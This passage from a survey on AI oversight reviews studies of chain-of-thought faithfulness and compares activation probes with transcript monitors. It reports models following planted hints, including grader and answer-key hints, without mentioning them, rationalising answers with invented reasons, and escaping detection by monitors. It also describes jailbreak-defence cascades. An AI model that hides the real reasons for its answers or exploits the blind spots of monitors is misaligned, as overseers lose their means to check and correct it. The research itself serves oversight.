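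| Hint | Cases | Faithful, phrase search and panel | Faithful, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

When the hint was the professor's opinion, 883 transcripts passed the phrase search but failed Sonnet's check, while only 2 did the reverse. A transcript might mention the professor and then argue for the same option on other grounds. The phrase search counts that as faithful because the hint appears, whereas Sonnet checks for signs that the model relied on it. The phrase search is enough for an overseer who only wants a warning that something could have swayed the model. The methods also rank models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B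 first by one and seventh by the other.

Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 60 percent faithful about hints that were suggestions from someone else, and 0 percent faithful about hints in grading code. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, later found that such rates are also sensitive to small changes in how a prompt presents the hint.

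Anthropic has since said that hint tests do not work on recent Claude models because these models no longer use the hints. But Redwood Research found that all ten Claude models it tested still followed hints, though the newer ones did so less often. Across thirty models from several companies, faithfulness was higher when the hint was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because a model that switches to a correct hinted answer may have solved the question itself on its second try. After Redwood dropped every question that a model could solve on a repeat attempt, the gap shrank to 19 points.

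OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints in these tests and rarely mentioned them. But like most of the newest models, they show only a summary of their reasoning, and the full transcript may have mentioned a hint that the summary left out.

### When the transcript mentions the hint and the answer doesn't

In a third analysis of these experiments, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the transcript with the answer a user would see, using a simple search for words related to the hint in each.

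| Where hint-related words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Transcript only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

These are shares of the 10,506 responses, out of about 35,000, in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. They measure how often models left out a hint they had followed, not how often they follow hints. The paper's definition would also include cases where the model would have given that wrong answer without the hint, and at these models' error rates there should be about 2,000 of those. But the five text hints account for 10,320 of the cases, only 44 more than in *Lie to Me*, which excluded such cases, so the paper probably excluded nearly all of them too.

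The answers showed no trace of the hint in 67.2 percent of cases, compared with 12.2 percent for the transcripts. This difference is a strong argument for giving overseers the transcript. It is weaker evidence that models hide their reasons, because many of the answers were a single letter, which left no room for an explanation.

The word search counted common words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can appear in a transcript that ignores the hint, and it missed paraphrases. The 11.8 percent is also a lenient estimate of how often the reasoning fails to account for the hint. In nearly the same set of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 classified about 30 percent of the transcripts as not openly relying on the hint.

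### Cutting and altering the text

Hint tests check whether a transcript leaves out one cause of the answer, but they don't show whether the written steps contributed to the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting transcripts short, inserting mistakes into them, paraphrasing them or replacing them with filler. How much the answers depended on the transcript varied widely between tasks.

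*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that cutting text from a transcript shows whether the model needs that text, while inserting an error shows whether the text constrains what comes next. For example, a model that recalls the factors of 3,599 at once will still answer "composite" if someone deletes its divisions, but it might change its answer if someone inserts the false line "59 leaves a remainder of 1".

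A capable model can also look unfaithful because it doesn't need the transcript to reach its answer. Lanham and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its transcript more than both smaller and larger models did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examined this measure on other models. The worry in its title is that a larger model may keep its answer without the text because it can solve the problem internally, perhaps by the same method the text describes.

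Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested single steps. They inserted an error at one step, deleted everything after it and measured the model's remaining preference for the correct answer. Their measure starts from the margin M, the score of the correct answer's first token minus that of its strongest rival, scaled so that models are comparable:

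effect = 100 × (M(clean) − M(corrupted)) / |M(clean)|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 75. If the error instead raises the margin to 6, the effect is −50, which means the model favoured the correct answer more strongly without the intact reasoning.

The experiment used three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 100 problems per task. On grade-school arithmetic, the average effect was 96 to 97 for two of the models and 61.5 for Gemma 2. On logic puzzles, it was 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder, 20.6 for Llama 3.1 and −52.5 for Gemma, which still got 99 percent of the puzzles right. Gemma could evidently solve the puzzles without its written logic, so whether an answer depends on this kind of text can vary by model.

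Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" 70 to 85 percent of the way through the text, after which steps have little effect or a negative one. In their results, the horizon ranges from 62 to 100 percent, and for two models on the logic puzzles it was the last step. They define the horizon as the step with the largest effect, so later steps must have smaller effects. They acknowledge that the deletions also make a small effect hard to interpret. If an error at step 7 does little harm, the model may have ignored step 7, or the first six steps may already have been enough.

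Late steps seem to matter less in larger reasoning models. Scalena and colleagues cut transcripts off at successive points and found that the steps after a model had settled on its answer had only a limited effect on that answer. These later steps can be performative even if the model needed some of the earlier ones.

### Predicting what the model would do

If a transcript gives the real reasons for an answer, a reader should be able to predict how the answer changes when those reasons change. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a way to test this. The researcher changes the factor that is decisive according to the transcript, asks the question again and checks whether both answers fit the stated reasoning. A hint test works similarly, with the hint as the factor that changes.

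*Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary prompts, where nobody has planted a hint. In one example, a model chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* and gave as its reason that the show had been a big hit, but this was not the real reason. Other transcripts contained no false reason but left out too much for a reader to predict the choice. Even so, for the small model Qwen3-8B, none of the interpretability tools tested led to better predictions than the text alone.

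Prediction tests cover only the changes that a researcher thinks to make. They can also overstate how well a transcript reports the model's reasoning, because a knowledgeable reader may predict the answer without using the transcript. For example, anyone who can factor 3,599 will expect the model to answer "composite" regardless of what reasoning it writes.

### Hints that take work to use

Most planted hints give the answer directly, so a model can use them without writing out any reasoning. Critics argue that hint tests therefore provide little evidence about the judgments a model computes.

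METR tested this argument on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. It first asked the models to decode each hint without reasoning. The three hints it had copied from Anthropic were all trivial, meaning the models got them right at least 99 percent of the time. METR then wrote harder ones, for a total of 131. In one, a note attached to a code change gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

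METR used difficult math problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that a model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer very likely came from the hint. That inference is weaker with multiple-choice questions. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the GPQA questions twice with no hints, the model corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second try. An ordinary hint test could have counted those corrections as unfaithful.

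METR collected 21,272 runs with hints that the models could not use without written reasoning. Only three of those runs plausibly contained neither the model's main steps nor a mention of the hint.

That result depends on what METR calls relaxed faithfulness, under which a transcript can be faithful if it shows the calculation, even if it misstates where the calculation came from. In METR's example, the hint is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". If the model writes that it saw the multiplication in a dream, then works out 16 and adds 7, the transcript is faithful by the relaxed standard. Under the strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the hint, the models were not reliably faithful even when the hints were complex.

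The finding is also less surprising than it looks from the numbers. If a model cannot use a hint without writing, it must write something every time it succeeds. METR's more informative finding is that another model, OpenAI's o3, could follow what the models wrote.

METR also gave o3 each model's transcript and answer, but not the hint, and had it judge whether the model had used a hint. o3 caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of those that didn't. It caught about 99 percent even when the hint was trivial, so a transcript can show that a model used a hint even if the model doesn't openly acknowledge it. The test may have been easier than real monitoring, because the runs without hints came from easier problems and METR's prompt pushed the models to use the hints.

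METR's results support the critics about the calculation itself. They are less reassuring about influences that act in a single step, which can also affect a long calculation. For example, a model may have to write down its divisions of 3,599, but it can stop at 53 because a professor said the number was prime without writing that reason down. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can tip individual choices like this while the reasoning still sounds plausible. It argues that such nudges could produce some harmful behaviour but would not permit complex scheming.

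The results are also limited to hints that the models of 2025 could not decode without writing. GPT-6 Astra can work out much more without writing than those models could, so some of METR's hardest hints may now be trivial. Researchers would have to measure the hints' difficulty again before applying the results to newer models.

### Is the transcript the reasoning?

In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should treat a model's changing internal states as its reasoning, and the transcript as only a partial view of them. Wang compares three hypotheses: that the benefits of reasoning come mainly from the internal states, from the written text, or from extra computation of any kind.

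There is evidence that the answer can depend on the written text, on extra computation and on the model's internal states. Some systems have the model write a program and then run it to get the answer, so the text plainly determines the result. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit of written reasoning, which favours the view that the benefit comes from extra computation. Wang cites two lines of evidence for the role of internal states. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that probes can predict whether an answer will be correct before the model has fully written it out, and other experiments improved reasoning by changing activations directly.

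Wang also compared improving the text, improving the internal states and adding computation, with equal resources for each. Improving the internal states gave the best accuracy on grade-school mathematics, by 1.9 points. Improving the text was best by 2.3 points on questions where the model had to follow a written plan for looking up facts, and adding computation was best by 3.4 points on competition mathematics. No method was clearly best on programming. On grade-school mathematics, corrupting the text while keeping the relevant internal states did 4.9 points less harm than corrupting those states while keeping the text. On the questions with written plans, corrupting the text did more harm.

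Wang concludes that internal states are the best default explanation, but that the text takes priority when a task makes it part of the computation. The margins are small, and each result depends on the quality of the method chosen for its category. The written plans also mattered because the experiment required the model to follow them.

The two sides disagree less than Wang's title suggests. All of a transformer's computation takes place in its layers, so in that sense its reasoning is always internal. But according to the serial-depth argument, the results of a long calculation still have to pass through the text. In tests by Mehrafarin and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B solved far more grade-school problems when it wrote out its reasoning, so the text helped even in a setting that favors Wang's view. METR compares the transcript to a scratchpad that a model uses as a tool, rather than a story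 it writes about itself. A judgment that a model can't reach without that scratchpad falls under Wang's exception.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also defend transcripts as evidence. They argue that a transcript which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text could list everything that influenced a network. In their tests on three small chat models, at least 80 percent of the transcripts behind a switch to the hinted answer failed to mention the hint. They then measured whether these transcripts had nevertheless carried its influence. Let p be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

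direct effect = p(hint, original transcript) − p(no hint, original transcript)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted transcript) − p(no hint, original transcript)

The hinted transcript is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose p is 0.10 with neither the hint nor that transcript, 0.40 with only the hint and 0.35 with only the transcript. The direct effect is then 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.25. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and task. The transcript pushed the models towards the hinted answer even after the researchers removed the hint, so it was more than a justification added afterwards. With the metadata hint, which gives the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger.

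Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many transcripts per question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 transcripts mentioned the professor was close to 90 percent, which they take as a sign that the transcripts are incomplete. But if each transcript has a 13 percent chance of mentioning the professor, the chance across 16 is 89 percent, and at that rate an overseer who sees one transcript would miss the hint most of the time. For the metadata and black-square hints, extra samples made little difference.

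### Omission, rationalisation and illegibility

A transcript can leave out something that influenced the answer (omission), give reasons that did not produce the answer (rationalisation), or contain text that the reader can't understand (illegibility).

A transcript that omits the professor's opinion gives an incomplete explanation of the answer, but it may still report correctly what the model concluded. The opinion may lead a model to the wrong answer whether or not the model mentions it. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the models more open about such influences in Young's comparison, and it still followed the professor on 328 of 498 questions. When the transcript leaves the opinion out, the overseer loses a warning that the conclusion needs checking.

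Rationalisation can also distort the conclusion. In one of Young's examples, R1's reasoning supported the option that diabetes raises the risk of urinary infections, but the hint pointed to a claim about catheters. R1 chose the hinted option and defended it with a medical mechanism that appeared nowhere in its reasoning. Someone who saw only the answer would have been misled about what R1 took to be true. Young picked such examples by hand, so they don't show how common this is. Rationalisation inside the transcript can also influence the answer, because the model goes on to read its own text. Zaman and Srivastava measured indirect effects which show that a slanted argument can make the hinted answer more likely even without the hint.

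An illegible transcript hides the explanation but doesn't necessarily affect the answer. R1-Zero's transcripts were hard to read, yet its mathematics improved greatly during the same training. Clear transcripts can also mislead. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important the steps of a transcript look with how much they affect the output, and warns against treating the two as the same. An overseer can at least see when a passage makes no sense, but may not notice an omission or a fluent rationalisation.

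## On the same task, which channel predicts better?

In tests on the same cases, probes have usually predicted the model's behaviour better than transcript monitors. But these tests often gave the probes an advantage, because the probes learned from labelled examples while many monitors had only a prompt. In the most even comparison so far, a text monitor trained on the same labels did as well as the probe on arithmetic but much worse on common-sense questions. Systems that screen for harmful requests have caught more with both kinds of evidence than with either alone.

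### Predicting whether a model will refuse

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compared how well the two channels predict from a model's reasoning whether its final response will be safe, meaning a refusal. They gave harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border, to open reasoning models whose training on mathematics and science had weakened their earlier safety training. The transcripts often contain signs of both refusal and compliance. In one, the model s1.1 writes that the request is illegal and that it should not answer, then gives instructions anyway.

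To get labels, Chan and colleagues cut each transcript after every sentence, had the model respond from there, and had an automated judge rate the response. They compressed the last layer's activations at the end of a sentence to 50 numbers and fit a logistic regression probe on those numbers.

Seven graduate students in computer science tried the same task on 60 test examples. Some first studied the 100 labelled examples that the probe had trained on, and GPT-4.1 had those examples in its prompt. The probe got the highest F1 score. The students who had studied the examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they had picked up irrelevant cues such as transcript length. One said studying all the examples properly would have taken 20 hours. But if about a quarter of the test responses were safe, as in the full data, the F1 scores depended on only about 15 positive cases.

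With the full data, the probe predicted clearly better for the model s1.1-7B. The scores below are F1 from 0 to 100 on three sets of harmful requests, with "safe" as the positive class.

| Method | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, a small text model trained on the labels | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
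| Harmfulness classifier, applied to the transcript | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

Some of these text methods were weak baselines. The harmfulness classifiers judge whether a text is harmful, but a transcript can discuss a crime at length and still end in a refusal. GPT-4.1-nano is a small model and had no labelled examples. ModernBERT was trained on the labels, but it was the worst text method on two of the sets and the best on the third.

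Chan and colleagues looked through thousands of transcripts and found coherent English, so illegible reasoning doesn't explain the gap. The text classifiers got slightly worse as transcripts grew longer, while the probe's F1 stayed around 70.

The probe's lead was smaller on most of the other models, and it sometimes disappeared when measured by PR-AUC. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and it measures how well a method ranks the cases across all thresholds. These are the results on StrongReject, with the best text method in each column.

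| Model | Text, F1 | Probe, F1 | Text, PR-AUC | Probe, PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 52.1 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B | 46.8 | 54.8 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| s1.1-32B | 66.6 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.0 | 56.3 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.4 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 54.2 |

For the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a text classifier for harmfulness ranked the responses at least as well as the probe did. The probe's higher F1 on those models must therefore come largely from a better-placed threshold. An overseer could have narrowed the F1 gap by using a few labelled cases to adjust the classifier's threshold.

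Some of the information the probe used was available before the reasoning began, since some requests are more likely than others to draw a refusal. On StrongReject, the probe's F1 was about 50 with none of the transcript and rose steadily to between 75 and 80 with all of it. The rise from 50 is a better measure of what the probe gained from the reasoning than the final score is.

### Tasks that are hard to judge by reading

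For many simple detection tasks, having a language model read the transcript is enough. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* concludes that current models already score near the top of existing monitoring benchmarks, and offers five harder tasks. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues expanded the set to nine, choosing tasks on which GPT-5.2 did poorly when it read transcripts unlike the examples it had been given or tuned on.

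They compared GPT-5.2 with linear probes, attention probes, probes on sparse features (which a separate network extracts from the activations), and a word-count classifier. Most of the transcripts came from Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. To get reliable labels, they usually sampled many responses. For example, a model counted as "about to stop reasoning" only if it stopped soon in at least 45 of 50 continuations from the same point.

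Seven of the tasks have yes-or-no answers, which Ivanova and colleagues scored with

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A coin toss scores 0.25 and a monitor that always answers "yes" scores 0. In the table, "new material" means a different kind of question from the one used for training or tuning.

| What the method had to determine | Result |
|---|---|
| Will the model stop reasoning within 100 tokens? | Probes and word counts far ahead of GPT-5.2 |
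| Will Gemma 3, after repeated failure, use a command to delete itself? | Linear and sparse-feature probes ahead |
| Will this reasoning raise or lower the confidence the model later reports? | All methods near chance on new material |
| Did a user's opinion sway the answer? | GPT-5.2 0.83, linear probe 0.81; both near chance on new material |
| Did a professor's opinion sway the answer? | GPT-5.2 0.77, linear probe 0.66; on new material, attention probe 0.67, GPT-5.2 without examples 0.46 |
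| Is this an answer the model rarely gives? | Most methods barely above chance on new material |
| Is the transcript unusually long for this question? | GPT-5.2 strong, attention probe level with it |
| How undecided is the model at this point? | Attention probe best on familiar material; all methods worse than a constant guess on new material |
| Which earlier sentences can be cut without changing the answer? | No method particularly good |

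Trained classifiers beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks. The project looked for tasks on which a reader fails, so this count is weak evidence of how often probes would win elsewhere.

Thresholds also explain some of the wins here. In the first task, half of the correct answers were "yes", but on new material GPT-5.2 predicted "yes" at least 93 percent of the time. For example, a monitor that correctly identified 98 percent of the true stops but only 12 percent of the other cases would predict "yes" 93 percent of the time and have a g-mean² of 0.12. The probes had a threshold tuned on labelled data, but their AUROC was above 0.90, so they also had a much better signal on this task. On Gemma's self-deletion, however, the probes and GPT-5.2's confidence scores had similar AUROCs, and the gap came from poorly placed thresholds.

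Word counts did about as well as probes in several comparisons. Averaged over the seven yes-or-no tasks, only word counts and attention probes scored significantly above chance on new material. On familiar cases of the professor's hint, word counts scored 0.65 and the linear probe scored 0.66, though word counts fell to 0.40 on new cases. On the user's opinion, word counts had the smallest drop in score from familiar to new cases. Where word counts matched a probe, the text contained enough information for the task, and GPT-5.2 may have failed because nobody had shown it which words mattered.

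Ivanova and colleagues also found that a probe could succeed at one of their tasks by detecting uncertainty instead of deference. Models that gave in to a user's opinion had mostly been undecided throughout their reasoning, and a classifier given only a measure of how undecided the model was reached an AUROC of 0.83.

A later version of the project, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, adds human reviewers, who often did no better than chance. It concludes that no method is best on every task, since trained classifiers, language-model monitors and an AI agent with interpretability tools each did best on some.

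### Detecting a hint that the transcript leaves out

A transcript monitor is weakest when a hint has changed the answer and the transcript never mentions the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested probes on such cases in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions and called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, and "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway. Then they removed every response whose transcript mentioned the hint and tried to tell the two kinds apart.

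Their probe was a non-linear classifier that repeatedly adjusts itself to focus on the directions in the activations that most affect its predictions. They compared it with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that was given the prompt, the transcript, the answer and a description of how the hint worked. Applied at the end of the transcript, the probe had a higher AUROC than GPT-5-nano for all three models, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the whole transcript.

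The early probe's task is harder in practice, because the probe runs before the model's answer shows whether it followed the hint. Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82 when it had to separate motivated responses from all others, including those where the model resisted the hint.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to read which option the hint had pointed to. In one example with Qwen, accuracy at a middle layer was 99 percent at the start of the transcript, fell to about 25 percent in the middle, and rose to 95 percent at the end. With four options, 25 percent is chance, so a probe that read only one token halfway through would have done little better than guessing.

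The probe may have worked by comparing the hint with the model's own preference. Models can often recall the answer to questions like these, and Boppana and colleagues showed that a probe can read a recalled answer before the reasoning starts. If the activations already indicate B and the hint is C, a model that chooses C was probably swayed by the hint.

A strong reader could make much the same comparison by solving the question. Mirtaheri and Belkin used every option as a hint, so most hints were wrong, and a model that gives a wrong hinted answer has probably followed the hint. Ivanova and colleagues first allowed wrong hints in their own task, and monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96, largely by checking whether the answer was right. The researchers then switched to correct hints to remove that shortcut. GPT-5-nano may have predicted less well than the probe because it was less able to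 answer the questions, as a weak overseer would also be.

### Giving both channels the same labels

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, came closest to comparing the two channels on equal terms. They trained a text monitor and a probe on the same labels, and also prompted Qwen3-14B to act as a monitor without training it for the task. They studied a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained to follow hints at different rates. Every hint gave the correct answer, and they counted a case as positive if the hint had changed the model's answer to match it. The table gives average AUROCs for the version of the model that writes out its reasoning.

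| Questions | Prompted monitor | Text monitor trained on labels | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, familiar set | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Arithmetic, new set | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Common sense, familiar set | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Common sense, new set | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Training the text monitor on labels improved it by only 1 to 4 points, so in this experiment a lack of labels explains little of the probe's lead on common-sense questions.

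The difference between the two subjects seems to arise because hints more often cause a visible mismatch between reasoning and answer in arithmetic. When a hint had changed the arithmetic answer, that answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent otherwise. A reader can see that "1200 / 20 = 60" doesn't lead to the answer 75. On common-sense questions, the model could usually write a plausible argument for the hinted option, and an equivalent mismatch appeared in 26 percent of cases where the hint had changed the answer and 7 percent of the others. To test this explanation, Ferreira and colleagues paired the hint-driven answers with reasoning from unrelated examples, which forced a mismatch. The trained text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

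The probe in the table read the activations at the answer, where the model can draw on both the hint and its reasoning. When Ferreira and colleagues limited both methods to the reasoning alone, the text monitor mostly did better than the probe on arithmetic. The probe kept some advantage on common-sense questions, but both methods scored lower there.

They also tried the probe on two models that reason in vectors instead of words. It reached AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.85 on the new arithmetic questions, not far below the 0.91 for written reasoning. On the new common-sense questions, it reached 0.74 for one model but only 0.53, close to chance, for the other.

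The arithmetic result is more relevant to computed judgments. A calculation limits which answers the text can support, so an answer that came from somewhere else tends to stand out. But a model with 1 billion parameters may be unusually likely to leave the contradiction visible, and these models learned to follow hints by training on examples made for that purpose.

### What a fair comparison would control

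In principle, activations contain at least as much information as the transcript, because the model computes activations for every token it has written. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) formalizes this by comparing an ideal monitor that sees the prompt and the transcript with one that also sees the model's internal state. The gap between their accuracies depends on how much information about the monitored behaviour the internal state adds to the transcript.

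Real probes and transcript monitors fall far short of these ideals. A probe often reads only one layer and is limited to what it learned from its training examples. A transcript monitor has access to less of the model, but it has a language model's general knowledge and can follow an argument. A published comparison therefore measures two particular tools, and a different probe or monitor could reverse the result.

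The most obvious imbalance is in labelled data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on invented conversations to recognize when a request could have serious consequences. On real conversations and other unfamiliar data, the probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. After further training on examples from the new settings, the probes outperformed the best prompted monitor, a 70-billion-parameter Llama. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the trained text monitors the same extra examples. They also used GPT-4o to label both the training and the test data, so a probe could score higher by learning how GPT-4o tends to label.

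An average score can also hide how well a method works at the low false-alarm rates an overseer needs. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed only 1 percent of harmless conversations to raise an alarm, their best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55 percent. Neither caught enough to be the only safeguard in a system where every alarm interrupts a user.

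Researchers can overstate a probe's performance by trying every layer and reporting the one that does best on the test data. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data and saving the test data for the final evaluation. It also compares its probes with word counts from the prompt. The probes' advantage was modest before the model reasoned and much larger afterwards. The reasoning evidently added information, but the comparison doesn't show whether the transcript also contained it, because the word counts covered only the prompt.

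Most of these comparisons also concern behaviour, such as whether a model refuses, stops or follows a hint. Someone overseeing a model's judgments needs to know whether its conclusions are correct, and the evidence on that question is less favourable to probes. In the study by Subhnil and colleagues, a probe predicted wrong answers only slightly better than a few simple features of the transcript did.

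A matched comparison of the two methods on computed judgments would use problems that the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. It would include right and wrong attempts at the same problems, so that neither method could succeed by recognizing hard questions. The text monitor and the probe would train on the same labelled attempts, and both would receive the reasoning up to the same token and give a confidence score. The researchers would choose layers, prompts and thresholds on separate problems, then test both methods on a new kind of problem. Comparing both methods with a word-count classifier on the same transcripts would show how much either gained over simple cues. Testing both small and large text monitors would show whether the result depends on the monitor's ability to solve the problem.

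### Do the two channels miss the same mistakes?

An overseer who can use both channels may care less about which one is better than about whether they fail on the same cases. Suppose a probe and a transcript monitor each miss 20 percent of a model's mistaken conclusions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same mistake 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. If they always miss the same mistakes, adding the second channel achieves nothing and the figure stays at 20 percent. In between,

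joint misses = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the share that each channel misses and r is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the two channels together miss 12 percent. If one channel tends to succeed exactly where the other fails, r is negative and the figure drops below 4 percent.

False alarms add up too. Suppose each channel also wrongly flags 5 percent of correct conclusions, and 100 of the model's 1,000 conclusions are mistaken.

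| Rule | Mistakes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Flag if either channel does, independent errors | 96 | 88 | 52% |
| Flag only if both do, independent errors | 64 | 2 | 97% |
| Either rule, identical errors | 80 | 45 | 64% |

Combining the channels catches 16 more mistakes but also raises 43 more false alarms. An overseer might have caught some of those 16 just by lowering the threshold on a single channel. Combining them is therefore shown to help only if it catches more mistakes than a single channel does at the same false alarm rate.

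How much the probe's and monitor's misses overlap probably depends on the kind of mistake. In the earlier example, where the model stops dividing 3,599 at 53 and answers "prime", a probe trained on the model's answers and a monitor prompted to report its conclusion will both return "prime" and miss the error. A monitor that checks the work might detect that the model never tried 59, and a correctness probe might respond to the difficulty of the question. Those two would fail for different reasons, so their misses should overlap less.

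### Combinations that researchers have measured

The best evidence that the errors differ comes from Anthropic's work on defending against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined a linear probe with a text classifier that reads the conversation. On about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, the scores of the probe and the text classifier were less correlated than the scores of two text classifiers. A weighted average of the probe's and text classifier's scores let fewer attacks through than either alone or the two text classifiers combined. Every system's threshold was set to refuse 0.1 percent of a sample of ordinary conversations, so the combination did not stop more attacks by refusing more ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights on the test data, but equal weights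 did almost as well.

Running a text monitor on everything is expensive, so most combined systems use a cascade, in which the cheap method reads every case and forwards some of them to the expensive one. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) gives the cost of a cascade, which for two stages is

cost = c₁ + β × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of compute the two methods use per case, and β is the share of cases that the first method forwards to the second. A probe uses almost no compute, so if it forwards 8 percent of cases, the whole system uses about 8 percent as much compute as running the monitor on all of them.

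A cascade can't catch a mistake that its first stage doesn't forward. If the probe in the example forwards only the conclusions it would flag on its own, the 20 mistakes it missed never reach the monitor. Designers therefore set a low threshold for forwarding. In Anthropic's production version, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe forwarded about 5.5 percent of traffic, while the complete system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal.

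That system used about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier text classifier that read every conversation. In roughly 198,000 attempts to break it, testers found one serious vulnerability, compared with two in 226,000 attempts for the earlier classifier. These are too few vulnerabilities to show that the cascade is safer, but there is no sign that using less compute made it weaker.

For requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues used a different forwarding rule. They accepted the probe's judgment when its score was very high or very low and sent the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One such cascade had a lower error than Gemini Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Another, which sent 8 percent of cases to Gemini Flash, had a lower error than either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

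McKenzie and colleagues forwarded the cases closest to the probe's median score to a language model, then averaged the two scores. This cascade could outperform both the probe and the language model even when the language model was worse than the probe, which again suggests that they made different errors. When the language model was better than the probe, the cascade typically matched its accuracy with a half to a third of the compute. It did not improve on the best accuracy of the strongest language model.

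Adding a second signal doesn't always help. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tried to predict early whether a model's reasoning would end. After 50 tokens, a probe had an AUROC of 0.615, and simple measures such as repetition and the model's uncertainty about the next token had 0.541. A classifier that used both did about as well as the probe alone, because the simple measures were so close to chance that they had little to add.

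Some of the gain from a cascade also does not depend on activations. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) combined several cheap judges to detect five types of false or unsupported statement. On three types, the cascade was 0.6 to 2.6 points more accurate than GPT-6 Sol, a frontier model, at 1.2 to 3.3 percent of its estimated cost. On the other two, it was 3.9 and 7.1 points less accurate. The best settings differed by type, so an overseer would need labelled examples of each type to choose them.

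The systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and McKenzie and colleagues all judge requests or conversations, not long chains of reasoning. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* reports the nearest test on reasoning transcripts. It combined all its methods, chose the combination on familiar material and scored it on new material. The combination beat human reviewers on six of seven tasks, but the reviewers often did no better than chance, and none of the tasks was to judge whether the model's conclusion was correct.

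## How can a weak overseer train a probe on answers it cannot check?

A weak overseer can train a probe on easier questions it can check, or use a method that needs no labels. Both have worked in some tests, but neither guarantees that the probe will read the model's judgment on harder questions. In tests on small models, probes trained on recalled facts often failed on statements that took several steps to check.

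Labels for correctness require the right answers, and a probe trained on the model's own answers learns only to predict those answers.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

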